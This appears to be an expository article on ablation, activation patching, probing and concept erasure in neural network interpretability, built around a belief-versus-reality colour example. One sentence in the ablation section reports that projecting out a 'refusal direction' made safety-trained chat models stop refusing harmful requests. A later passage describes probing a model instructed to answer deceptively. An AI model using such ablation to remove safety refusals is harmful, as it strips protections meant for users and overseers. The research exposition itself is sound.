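# Necessity and sufficiency tests for subspaces in neural network representations

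## Activations, subspaces and the two kinds of intervention

In a necessity or sufficiency test, an experimenter removes a small part of a neural network's internal state, or replaces it with the same part from a run on another input, and records how the output changes. The part is usually a subspace, meaning all the linear combinations of a few directions in the space of possible states. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which explains what a network does from its internal computations, use these tests to decide what the part represents and whether the network depends on it.

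Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, gave language models short texts in which Anna believes a cup is blue but the cup is really red. A capable model answers "blue" to a question about Anna's belief and "red" to a question about the cup. Here the colour is the content, and belief or reality is the condition under which it appears. The model's internal states for "blue" may be nearly the same in a text where blue is only Anna's belief and in another where it is the cup's real colour, but a few directions may still distinguish the two cases. Those directions span the distinguishing subspace.

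This observation has several possible explanations. The model may have one format for colours and attach a small marker to it, or the few directions may be the measurable part of a difference between two formats that later computation handles differently. The difference could also be a by-product of the wording that has no effect on any answer. All three explanations predict highly similar states, so measuring similarity cannot distinguish between them. They differ in what they predict would happen if someone changed the state.

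### States, layers and the score

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector of d numbers, where d is often several thousand. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. An activation, or state, is the vector at one layer and one token position. In a transformer, the architecture behind today's chat assistants, each layer contains an attention module, which brings in information from other positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each position separately. The layer adds both outputs to the vector it received. With a normalisation step left out, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write this as

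h(ℓ) = h(ℓ − 1) + attention output + MLP output

so that the state at layer ℓ is the initial vector plus everything the layers up to that point have added. This running sum is the residual stream. An edit to the stream at one layer therefore enters the input of every later layer. The sum also holds on to leftovers: whatever an early layer added stays there until some later layer happens to cancel it, whether or not anything still needs it.

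From the final state the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Experimenters usually score a run by a logit difference, here logit(blue) − logit(red), which is positive when the model gives blue a higher probability than red. The subtraction cancels anything that raises both logits equally, such as a component that promotes colour words in general. Heimersheim and Nanda trust this measure most in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), because logits are close to a linear function of the residual stream and probabilities are not. Adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

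The choice of score can change the finding. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compares probability and logit difference on factual recall in GPT-2 XL. For one way of building the contrasting prompts, the relative weight of the last token of the subject's name was 4.33 with probability and 1.22 with logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the logit difference has a weakness too. It rises if the right answer's logit goes up or the wrong answer's logit goes down, so an edit that merely damages a run in which the model favoured the wrong answer can look like a partial repair. They advise checking the two logits separately.

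### Splitting a state

To define a subspace of rank k, take k directions of length one at right angles to each other and write them as the columns of a matrix U. The matrix has d rows and k columns, and UᵀU = I, the identity matrix. The product Uᵀh gives the state's k coordinates along those directions. Multiplying by U again places those coordinates back in the full space, so the matrix

P = UUᵀ

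projects any state onto the subspace. Every state then splits into two parts at right angles, h = Ph + (I − P)h. The first part is all that the state holds inside the subspace, and the second is everything else.

The projector UUᵀ depends only on the subspace, not on the particular directions chosen as the columns of U. Rotating those columns with a k-by-k rotation Q leaves the projector unchanged, because UQQᵀUᵀ = UUᵀ. *Prior Directions* (2026) notes the same invariance for its readouts and edits, which depend only on the projector. An experiment that edits a whole four-dimensional subspace therefore does not show what its second basis direction means.

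Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) argue in *Causal Abstraction* for using directions rather than individual neurons, because high-level concepts seem to be spread over overlapping sets of neurons, so overwriting any one neuron disturbs several concepts and captures none of them completely. The projector still covers the older practice of editing single neurons as a special case, which Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) describe in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* as editing a subspace whose directions run along the neuron axes. Setting P = I selects the entire state.

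### Removing and copying

Ablation replaces the part of the state inside the subspace with an uninformative value:

h′ = (I − P)h + Pm

Here m is a reference state. Setting m = 0 deletes the component (zero ablation), while setting m to the average state over a dataset gives every input the same typical value (mean ablation). Heimersheim and Nanda find the mean slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for an activation. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes a well-known use of zero ablation, in which researchers projected a single "refusal direction" out of the output of every model component in safety-trained chat models. The models then stopped refusing harmful requests.

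Patching fills the gap with the corresponding part of another run:

h′ = (I − P)h_receiver + P h_donor

The experimenter first runs the model on the donor text and stores its state at a chosen layer and position. The experimenter then runs the model on the receiver text, replaces the subspace part of the state there with the donor's, and lets the remaining layers compute as usual. Many papers call this an interchange intervention. In an example from Steele and colleagues, Anna believes the cup is blue in the receiver text, and the donor has the value red. Copying one low-rank part of the state as the model answers changes the answer from blue to red.

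*ReFT* (2024) writes the same operation as the receiver's state plus a correction, or h_receiver + P(h_donor − h_receiver) in the present notation. The correction is zero where donor and receiver agree inside the subspace, so a patching experiment can only detect what differs between its two texts. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" shows where the model handles the landmark, while activations from the Italian version of the prompt show where it handles the language and may not affect its recall of the fact.

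A state with two numbers is enough to show the arithmetic. Let the subspace be the line along the unit vector u = (0.6, 0.8), and let v = (0.8, −0.6) be the unit vector perpendicular to it. The projector P = uuᵀ has rows (0.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64). The receiver is (2, 1), from a "blue" text, and the donor is (1, −2), from a "red" text.

The receiver's coordinate along u is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, so its part inside the subspace is 2u = (1.2, 1.6) and its remainder is (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6). Zero ablation leaves only this remainder. Mean ablation uses the average of the two states, m = (1.5, −0.5). The part of m inside the subspace is (0.3, 0.4), and adding it to the receiver's remainder gives (1.1, −0.2). The donor's coordinate along u is 0.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 2 = −1, so patching adds −u = (−0.6, −0.8) to the receiver's remainder and gives (0.2, −1.4).

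| State | Vector | Along u | Along v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Donor | (1, −2) | −1 | 2 |
| Receiver after zero ablation | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 1 |
| Receiver after mean ablation | (1.1, −0.2) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Receiver after patching | (0.2, −1.4) | −1 | 1 |

Every edit changes both raw numbers, even though it acts along only one direction. Suppose the later layers set the logit difference, blue minus red, equal to the coordinate along u. The receiver then scores 2 and answers blue, the patched run scores −1 and answers red, and zero ablation gives 0, which favors neither answer. The patched state also pairs a coordinate of −1 with a coordinate of 1, a combination that occurred in neither original run. Grant and colleagues show that common interventions often push states outside the range a network produces by itself.

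Ablation and patching differ in whether the replacement carries specific information about another input, but both keep (I − P)h and replace only Ph. Mean ablation amounts to patching with an average activation as the donor. Geiger and colleagues accordingly treat patching, ablation and concept erasure within a single theory of interventions on causal models.

### Readable information and used information

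Before intervening, researchers often look for a candidate subspace with a probe, a simple classifier, usually linear, that learns to predict a variable from activations. They collect states with known labels, such as "believed" and "real", fit weights W and an offset b so that Wh + b predicts the label of state h, and measure accuracy on held-out states. High accuracy means the variable can be read from the state. The rows of W span a subspace, which researchers can then ablate or patch.

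A probe can read a property from a subspace that the network does not use. If the later layers in the table's example computed the logit difference along v instead of u, a probe on u would still separate the two states without error, but every edit along u would leave the score at exactly 1. This can easily happen in real networks because the residual stream contains leftover information. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) added a property that varied as random noise and did not help with the task, and probes still recovered it from the trained network considerably above chance.

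A language model's activations can also contain the correct answer when its output is wrong. In one condition of *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer identified the correct answer with accuracy 0.739, about 37 times chance, on the trials where the model had answered incorrectly.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured the gap by intervention. They took a truthfulness probe for Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which was instructed to answer deceptively, and used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network, to split the model's activations into many separate features. Ablating features that ranked high both for the probe and for the model's own True/False margin flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many features were removed. Ablating features that ranked high for the probe alone flipped 6%,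 and ablating random features flipped 1%. The probe had therefore identified features that affected the answers well above the random level, but its weights were a poor guide to what drove the answers.

The gap between how accurately a probe reads a variable and how much the network uses it varies, so use cannot be estimated from accuracy alone. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that task variables are linearly readable in a recurrent puzzle-solving network, but that removing the probe's directions has about as little effect as removing random ones. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), one method recovered the relation between a concept and its parent category in four models. The directions it found also had a fairly strong influence on word predictions in two Llama models, but in Qwen3 14B they were often readable and had only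 a weak effect. Barez and colleagues caution that a failed probe does not prove a variable is absent, because the classifier may be too simple for the way the network stores it.

In the cup example, Steele and colleagues trained a probe that could perfectly distinguish belief from reality using the colour token in one model, even though the same subspace controlled the colour answer in both conditions. The probe's accuracy shows that a difference exists, but not whether it has any effect. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) proposed the now standard next step, which is to remove the property from the representation and measure the effect on the main task.

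### The usual gloss

Researchers commonly say that ablation tests necessity and patching tests sufficiency. In an appendix, Barez and colleagues call a component necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears when the component is removed, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. In the cup example, a subspace would be necessary for the answer "blue" if the model could not output that answer without it, and sufficient if copying it into a "red" run made the model output "blue".

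The terms are not always used this way. Heimersheim and Nanda use both for patching. Copying activations from a run with the behaviour into a run without it tests sufficiency, and copying them the other way tests necessity. They note that neither result implies the other. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) also computes necessity and sufficiency scores by patching. Its necessity score is the logit difference after patching corrupted activations into a clean run, minus the corrupted run's logit difference, divided by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs' logit differences. A score near 0 means the component is necessary, and a score near 1 means it is dispensable.

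We can apply that formula to the table, taking the clean run as the receiver, the corrupted run as the donor, and u as the only direction that affects the answer. Patching gives (−1 + 1)/(2 + 1) = 0, so the subspace looks fully necessary. Zero ablation gives one third, and mean ablation gives one half. The network and the subspace are the same in all three cases, so the results differ only because the replacement does.

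"Sufficient" needs similar care. The definition requires the copied subspace to act alone, but in a patching experiment the rest of the receiver's state stays in place and still contributes to the computation. The gloss is a reasonable first description of the two tests, but both halves need to be examined before a result can count as evidence that the model represents belief and reality in the same format.

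## What it means for a representation to be invariant and still tell conditions apart

Researchers often call a representation invariant across conditions, and the word can cover at least four claims. For the colour of Anna's cup they are:

- Similarity: the state for "blue" is nearly the same vector whether blue is Anna's belief or the real colour. The usual measures are cosine, which depends only on the angle between two states, and centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two whole sets of states.
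- Probe transfer: a probe that learned to read the colour from belief states also reads it from reality states.
- Shared variance: most of the variation among the states comes from the colour, and little comes from the condition.
- Interchangeability: copying the whole "blue" state from a belief run into a reality run, or the reverse, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged.

Similarity, probe transfer and shared variance depend only on the states. Interchangeability also depends on how later layers use the states, so the other three do not establish it. It also varies with the readout. Two states may be interchangeable when the model is asked what colour the cup is, but not when it is asked who thinks it is that colour. *Model Alignment Search* (2025) tests interchangeability between networks by substituting a variable, such as a running count, from one recurrent network's state into another's.

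Dittrich and Kinne (2025) define invariance differently in *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency*. They call a representation invariant if the target's distribution given the representation stays roughly stable across environments. The representation's values may change, so a state could move far between conditions and still count as invariant.

### A small direction with a large effect

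Let the content part of the state for "blue" be a vector of length 10. The condition adds 0.5t when blue is believed and −0.5t when blue is real, where t is a direction of length one at right angles to every content vector. Each state has squared length 10² + 0.5² = 100.25, and the inner product of the two "blue" states is 10² − 0.5² = 99.75, so

cosine = 99.75 / 100.25 = 0.995

which corresponds to an angle of less than six degrees. The condition accounts for 0.25 of the 100.25 units of squared length, or about 0.25%.

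A colour probe trained on belief states transfers perfectly to the other condition. The coordinate along t is 0.5 in every belief state, so it carries no information about colour there, and an ordinary probe gives it no weight. A second probe can separate the two conditions without error from the sign of that coordinate.

Suppose the later layers compute the logit difference between two answers with a weight of 20 on the coordinate along t. The condition then contributes 20 × 0.5 = 10 in a belief run and 20 × (−0.5) = −10 in a reality run. If nothing else affects the difference, the first answer has a probability of 99.995% in the belief run and 0.005% in the reality run, so swapping the two states reverses the answer even though their cosine similarity is 0.995.

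A cosine also needs a baseline. Suppose all colours share a large common component, with squared length 99, and differ only in mutually perpendicular parts of squared length 1. "Believed blue" and "believed red" then have a cosine of 99.25/100.25 = 0.990, so a cosine of 0.995 no longer suggests that two states are nearly identical. With many colours, the condition would account for about 0.25/1.25, or 20%, of the variance around the mean state, but still only 0.25% of the squared length.

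A very different arrangement can give the same cosine. Suppose a network writes the colour on a first coordinate in both conditions, as +10 for blue and −10 for red. It also writes a faint copy, +1 or −1, on a second coordinate, but only in reality runs. The two "blue" states are (10, 0) and (10, 1), and their cosine is again 0.995. A probe on the first coordinate transfers perfectly between conditions, and 99.5% of the variance lies along that coordinate. But suppose the network answers questions about belief from the first coordinate and questions about reality from ten times the second. Copying a belief state into a reality run then gives a logit difference of 0, which means both colours get equal logits. The network stores the colour in two formats, and the probe reads the one that the reality answer does not depend on.

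### What similarity indices count

To compute linear CKA, put the states from one condition in the rows of a matrix X and the states for the same contents in the other condition in the rows of Y. Subtract the mean row from each matrix, and take

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. In the example with the direction t, subtracting the mean removes the offset of ±0.5t completely and makes X and Y identical, so CKA is exactly 1. It would still be 1 if the offset were ±500t. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) describes the general property: CKA discards any translation of the whole cloud of states and keeps the inner products around its centre. A constant tag is a translation, so CKA between conditions cannot detect one of any size.

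Linear CKA weights the differences that remain after centring in proportion to their variance. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), which introduced CKA for comparing networks, notes that linear CKA resembles canonical correlation analysis (CCA) with each direction weighted by the variance it explains. CCA finds pairs of directions, one in each representation, whose coordinates correlate most strongly. SVCCA, a common variant, drops the low-variance directions before the comparison, as *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) explains.

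Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, measured how much such an index can miss. They deleted principal components from the last layer of the language model BERT, starting with those that account for the least variance. They counted the change as detectable once the measured distance between the original and reduced layers exceeded the typical distance between two BERT models trained from different random seeds. CKA reached that threshold only after they had deleted 97% of the components. By then the accuracy of a sentiment probe had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. Orthogonal Procrustes distance, which rotates one set of states onto the other and measures the remaining gap, did somewhat better, reaching the threshold at about 85%, with the probe at 70%.

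Variance, like probe accuracy, is a poor guide to behaviour. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, discuss a small network trained to classify an easy feature and a hard feature of the same input. It learned both perfectly, with a linear readout of the same layer producing both answers. The easy feature accounted for over 50% of that layer's variance and the hard one for about 5%. The pattern of distances among the network's states was very similar to that of a network trained on the easy feature alone and very different from that of one trained on the hard feature alone. The original experiments, in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), also added more easy features. With four of them, the hard feature would have been difficult to make out in the leading components without labels.

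CKA can also understate similarity. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows algebraically that adding irrelevant noise lowers CKA between otherwise identical representations, while *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) warns of spuriously high scores at some ratios of features to samples. In *Do Foundation Models Know Geometry?* (2026), CKA had no detectable relation to how closely two vision models matched in probe accuracy on physical measurements (rank correlation 0.03 over 28 pairs). One pair had nearly equal accuracy but a CKA of only 0.412.

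Cosine similarity has the same weakness when it is used to judge how much a layer matters to the output. In *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) scored each layer of a model by one minus the cosine between its input and its output. They proved that for any dataset of distinct inputs, there is a transformer that answers every item correctly but gets every item wrong without its lowest-scoring layer, and that this layer's score can be arbitrarily small. The construction relies on later layers amplifying a slight change. An effective readout weight of 20 could build up over several steps in the same way.

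Similarly, layer 16 of OLMo, a trained open language model, barely changes the direction of its input, but removing it cut accuracy by 66% on average over ten datasets. Across the middle layers, the correlation between the cosine score and the loss of accuracy had a magnitude of 0.46 in Pythia, 0.23 in Mistral and 0.15 in OLMo. The size of a change therefore gives some indication of the damage from removing a layer, and *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) likewise found that it correlated with ablation damage in a Qwen model and more weakly in a Falcon model.

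The direction of a change to a representation matters at least as much as its size. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) edited states in the open-weight model GPT-OSS to influence attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of attention. A direct edit just before layer 11 changed the state by about 2.5% of its length. Edits made one and two layers earlier had grown to about 3.0% and 3.5% by that point, but they had turned away from the direct edit, with cosines of 0.81 and 0.65, and their effect on layer 11 collapsed or changed sign. In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026), an intervention along a chosen direction in one attention component of a Qwen model repaired 13 of 27 wrong answers caused by rewording the prompt, while 108 draws of matched random directions repaired none.

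### Content, condition and interaction

Whether "shared content plus a tag" is a fair description depends on how the two parts combine. Take states for several contents c in each condition k, and write

h(c, k) = m + a(c) + b(k) + g(c, k)

Here m is the mean of all the states. The content part a(c) is the mean state for colour c over both conditions, minus m. The condition part b(k) is the mean state for condition k over all colours, minus m. The interaction g(c, k) is the remainder. Any set of states fits this equation, because g is defined as whatever the other terms leave out, so the fit is not evidence about how the states are structured. The substantive claim is that g is negligible.

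For a given colour, the shift from reality to belief is

h(c, belief) − h(c, reality) = b(belief) − b(reality) + 2g(c, belief)

If g is zero, every colour shifts by the same vector, which is the tag. Otherwise, blue and red shift differently, and a later layer that decodes the colour correctly in one condition may get it wrong in the other.

The two examples above are opposite extremes. With the direction t, the interaction is zero and the condition part is ±0.5t. With the faint copy, the condition part is zero because the belief states (10, 0) and (−10, 0) have the same mean as the reality states (10, 1) and (−10, −1), so the whole difference between conditions is interaction. Subtracting one condition's mean from the other's would therefore give no direction. A linear probe for the condition would also fail. The line segment joining the two belief states crosses the one joining the two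 reality states, so no straight boundary can classify more than three of the four states correctly.

Whether the interaction is negligible depends on its effect on the readout, which is w·g(c, k) for a linear readout with weights w. Its share of variance is the wrong measure, because a direction that accounts for little variance can still have a large effect on the readout. Estimating this effect requires several texts for each combination of colour and condition, to separate the interaction from random differences between texts. The result applies only to the colours and layer sampled.

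Even when a state is perfectly additive, that does not determine how the network uses the tag. Under a linear readout, the tag adds the same amount to the score whatever the colour is. It can shift the model towards "she thinks so", but it cannot make the model report Anna's colour in one run and the real colour in another. That requires a later step that in effect multiplies the tag and the content, as attention does when one vector determines how strongly the model copies another.

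### Rival readings of a small distinguishing subspace

A small subspace that separates belief from reality might be a tag on a shared format, a leftover of the input's wording, or the detectable part of a difference between two formats. It might also be a switch that selects which stored colour the network reads, or it might prepare the output and differ between conditions only because the answers differ. Each explanation predicts a different result when an experimenter copies only this subspace from a run in the other condition.

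| Reading | Result of copying the subspace | Further prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Tag | Answers about the condition change, by a similar amount for every colour | The reported colour stays the same |
| Switch | The model reports the other colour stored in the receiver | No change where belief and reality agree |
| Leftover of wording | No more change than with a random subspace | Rewording the texts removes or moves the separation |
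| Output preparation | The model moves towards the donor's answer | The effect depends on the form of answer requested |
| Edge of two formats | The answer is lost or stays as it was | A colour subspace from one condition fails in the other |

Patching a subspace can turn "blue" into "red" whether the subspace is a switch or prepares the output. A donor with different colours separates the two cases. Suppose that in the receiver Anna believes the cup is blue, the cup is really red, and the question is about her belief. In the donor, she believes the cup is green, the cup is really yellow, and the question is about reality. If the subspace is a switch, the patched model should answer "red", the cup's real colour in the receiver, but if the subspace prepares the output, the answer should move towards "yellow".

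In the faint-copy example, which has two formats, copying the second coordinate from a belief run into a reality run erases the answer, and copying it the other way does nothing. Neither edit converts one condition into the other. If a swap had no effect at all, the subspace could be a leftover, or the patch could be at the wrong layer or position. Removing the subspace would not by itself settle which, because deleting one probe's direction is not enough to erase a variable completely. No single swap separates all five readings, so an experiment has to combine several swaps.

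More than one of these readings can be true at once. A later layer may turn a leftover of the wording at an early layer into a switch, and a switch near the end of the network is hard to distinguish from preparation of the output.

### Replacing the invariant part

Two studies from 2026 instead look for the subspace that holds the content and then replace it. Here the content is a sentence's meaning and the condition is its wording, so this subspace should stay stable when only the wording changes.

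Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Features in Language Models*, built 1,400 groups of sentences around anchors such as "What is the official language of France?". Each group has 20 paraphrases and 20 sentences with a changed meaning, half of them on a different topic altogether. For each variant they took the difference Δ between its final-token state and the anchor's, and averaged the products ΔΔᵀ to obtain one matrix for paraphrases, S_p, and one for changed meanings, S_c. They then chose the directions v with the largest ratio

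λ(v) = vᵀS_c v / vᵀS_p v

after adding a small constant to the denominator for stability. These are directions along which a new meaning moves the state a lot and a new wording moves it little. The researchers estimated them from half of each group and used the other half as donors, in nine models of 4 to 16 billion parameters.

Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Fisher-IRG*, objected that this criterion measures how far a state moves and leaves out how much the movement affects the output. They paired paraphrases with changed-meaning sentences that had moved the state by nearly the same distance, within 10%. In 24.1% of such cases in Mistral, and 5.8% in LLaMA-3, the changed-meaning sentence altered the output at least twice as much. Their measure of alteration is the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they come apart. For a small movement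 δ of the state,

KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ

where F, the Fisher information matrix, records how sensitive the output probabilities are in each direction. Tanvir and Zhong replaced S_c and S_p with the average F around the changed-meaning and paraphrased states, and kept the 16 directions with the largest ratio.

The approximation is local, so it can be far off for large steps, as the example with the direction t shows. At a logit difference of 10, the probabilities are close to 0 and 1, so F along t is only 0.018. For the full step from +0.5t to −0.5t, the formula gives a KL divergence of 0.009, but the true value is about 10. Tanvir and Zhong therefore needed actual swaps to confirm the role of their subspace, as Dasgupta and colleagues did for theirs.

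| Part copied | Donor | Covariance method, range over nine models | Fisher method, mean over 21 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant subspace | Paraphrase | 0.034–0.052 | 0.003 |
| Invariant subspace | Changed meaning | 0.337–0.427 | 3.790 |
| Everything else | Paraphrase | 0.118–0.149 | 0.114 |
| Everything else | Changed meaning | 0.109–0.138 | 2.040 |

The entries are KL divergences between the original and the patched output. The 21 cases in the Fisher column are three sentence groups in each of seven language models, all at layer 10. The covariance column covers the four layers where the method gave the strongest separation. The columns use different sentences, layers and ways of summarising a text's state, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

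Both studies show that changing the content of the selected subspace changes the output much more than a paraphrase does. For the covariance method, part of that contrast follows from how the subspace is selected. A patch moves the state by P(h_donor − h_receiver), and the method chooses P to make this movement small for paraphrases. The held-out sentences rule out a fit to particular wordings, but a paraphrase would have a small effect even if the network were very sensitive to the subspace. A fairer comparison would match the lengths of the two edits.

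The rest of the state carries some meaning as well as wording. In all nine models of the covariance study, paraphrase donors changed the output through it slightly more than changed-meaning donors did, and Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that it mixes surface form with residual meaning. In the Fisher study, changed-meaning donors had more than half as much effect through the rest of the state as through the chosen subspace, and in one LLaMA-3 group the two effects were almost equal, at 1.000 and 1.010. Still, 16 directions had more effect than the thousands of others in every case. The evidence suggests that meaning is concentrated in the subspace but not cleanly separated from wording.

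KL divergence also doesn't show which answer the patched model would give. A large value could mean that the model gives the donor's answer, that it gives an unrelated one, or that its state is damaged. Neither set of swaps includes a random subspace of equal rank, which would show how much of the change comes from swapping any subspace of that size. A retrieval test in the Fisher study suggests that this omission matters. The test used 16 dimensions of the state to rank a paraphrase of a query above sentences with other meanings. The Fisher subspace ranked 95.9% of pairs correctly, the covariance subspace 91.4%, and a random subspace 91.6%.

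Dasgupta and colleagues used 32 directions per group but had only ten changed-meaning sentences per group to find them. A matrix averaged from ten products ΔΔᵀ has rank at most ten, so at least 22 of the 32 directions have a ratio of zero, and the criterion does not determine which directions these are. This is consistent with their finding that 1, 10 and 32 directions gave closely overlapping results.

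Tanvir and Zhong also compared the two kinds of subspace directly, estimating both from the same sentences in the same models. In the language models, the average cosine between matched directions was 0.056 to 0.071, close to the roughly 0.05 expected for two random 16-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space. Yet the Fisher subspace's ratio of changed-meaning to paraphrase effects was on average only about 1.2 to 1.4 times the other subspace's. Swaps from the donors can therefore have much the same effect in two subspaces that share almost no directions, so a successful swap does not show that either subspace is where the network stores the meaning.

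## Necessity: what removing a subspace establishes

Suppose an experimenter ablates the subspace that distinguishes belief from reality, and the model stops giving different answers to "What colour does Anna think the cup is?" and "What colour is the cup?" The usual conclusion is that the model needed the distinction. That inference has three premises:

1. The ablation removed the variable from the state.
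2. It removed nothing else that the behaviour needs.
3. The rest of the network did not make up for the loss.

If all of these assumptions hold, the behaviour fails after the edit if and only if it depended on the variable. If any assumption is false, either result can mislead. The behaviour may fail because the edit destroyed something besides the variable, or survive because the variable was still present or another part of the network took over.

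This form of the test goes back to *Amnesic Probing*, which tested whether BERT uses grammatical properties such as part of speech to predict words. It erased one property at a time and counted how many words the model still predicted correctly. It also included controls for collateral damage, which many later studies left out.

### Whether the variable is gone

A common shortcut is to fit a probe, delete the single direction along which it reads the variable, and measure the change in the model's accuracy. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows how this can fail, using an example in which a network writes a binary variable y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first coordinate. Deleting that coordinate leaves h′ = (0, y). The old probe now fails, but a new probe trained on the edited states reads y perfectly from the second coordinate. The model's accuracy collapses if the later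 layers use the first coordinate and stays the same if they use the second, even though y is still in the state in both cases.

Jiang found the same pattern in small, trained four-layer networks of five kinds: a transformer, two versions of the state-space model Mamba, and two older recurrent designs, LSTM and GRU. Each kind learned three tasks. In Parity, the model reports whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. In S3, it tracks the arrangement of three objects through a series of shuffles, and in Dyck-2, it reports how deeply nested the current bracket is. Four random seeds for each pairing of task and architecture gave 60 runs. In 58 of them, a probe refitted after one probe direction was deleted came within 0.02 of the original accuracy. On Dyck-2, the deletion reduced the transformer's task accuracy by close to a third, while the refitted probe lost no accuracy.

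Jiang concludes that neither a large drop in accuracy nor a zero drop shows whether the model needed the variable. This is plainly right for a zero drop. A large drop does show that later layers read the deleted direction, provided that deleting other directions with similar variance does no harm. In Jiang's controls, deleting such directions removed at most 0.004 of the model's accuracy above chance. But a large drop doesn't show how the model would perform without the variable, because deleting the direction didn't remove the variable.

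The states can also vary little along a probe's direction. In a pretrained Mamba model on Parity, they varied no more along the probe's direction than along a random one, so the ablation removed little and accuracy fell by only 0.02%. Refitting the probe on the edited states detects both problems and requires one extra fit.

### Erasing a subspace

If one direction is not enough, the obvious remedy is to keep going. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced the standard procedure, iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

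1. Train a linear classifier with weights W to predict the variable from the states.
2. Project every state onto the nullspace of W, the set of vectors for which Wh = 0. The classifier's output is now the same for every input.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected states, and project again.
4. Stop when no new classifier beats guessing the most common label.

Each classifier's directions are orthogonal to those already removed, so the sequence is equivalent to a single projection. For a binary variable, each round removes one direction.

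Jiang then deleted the resulting subspace while the models ran, which reversed the earlier conclusion. The effect is measured as the relative drop in accuracy, (clean − ablated)/(clean − chance), which is 1 when accuracy falls to chance. On Parity and S3, deleting a single direction had produced drops of 0 to 4.9% in every architecture. Deleting the subspace produced drops of 0.78 to 0.98 in nine of the ten pairings, while deleting random subspaces of the same rank produced drops of at most 0.039. An appendix to the same paper reports larger single-direction drops on Parity, 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer, but these are still smaller than the drops from deleting the subspace in those models, 0.46 and 0.95 respectively.

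The erasure was often incomplete. In seven of the ten pairings, some runs reached the limit of 100 deleted directions, out of 128 in the layer, before probes fell to chance. The clearest case is the LSTM trained on Parity, which lost 97% of its accuracy above chance after the deletion even though a fresh probe could still read the parity with 86% accuracy. The model therefore needed something in the subspace, but this result is weak evidence that it needed every linear trace of the parity.

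One Mamba run on Parity had the opposite result. Erasure took only 23 directions, after which a fresh probe scored 0.514 (chance is 0.5), but the model's accuracy did not change. The edit was at the last of the four layers, so no later layer could have recomputed the parity. Most likely, either the output stage used a nonlinear trace of the parity, or a linear trace remained that the probe missed.

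Erasure is harder in larger models. In fine-tuned versions of Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, whose states have 768 dimensions, only 4 of 16 runs reached chance after removing up to 256 directions. The drops on Parity were still large, at 0.71 and 0.89, compared with 0.024 and 0.013 for random subspaces. Jiang treats these as lower bounds on the drop from complete erasure. They are not lower bounds on the drop from losing parity alone, because the erasure removed up to a third of the layer's dimensions.

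### One direction, if it is the right one

Removing dozens of directions for a one-bit variable seems excessive, and it usually is. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear predictor can beat a constant guess, under any convex loss, exactly when every class has the same mean state. So it is enough to make the means equal. The method, least-squares concept erasure, does this with the smallest possible average change to the states:

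r(h) = h − W⁺QW(h − μ)

Here μ is the mean state. W now stands for a whitening matrix, which rescales the states so that they vary equally in all directions, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. Q projects onto the directions that correlate with the variable after whitening. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a binary variable has at most one such direction.

This is consistent with Jiang's example. If y is 1 or −1, the two states are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and their means differ along the diagonal. Deleting the diagonal sends both states to (0, 0), which removes both copies of y. The probe's direction, (1, 0), gives y correctly, but deleting it leaves the second copy in place. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) made the same comparison for gender in word vectors. A single projection along the difference between means kept linear classifiers from recovering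 gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP did, and it changed the neighbourhoods of other words less.

The choice of erasure method can change the conclusion. To remove 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT, INLP deleted 360 dimensions and LEACE deleted 17. INLP did the most damage at layer 6, while LEACE had only mild effects up to layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11. A researcher with only the INLP results would have concluded that BERT uses part of speech mainly in its middle layers. Repeating Jiang's Parity experiment with the mean-difference direction alone would show how much of the damage comes from removing parity and how much from removing the other directions.

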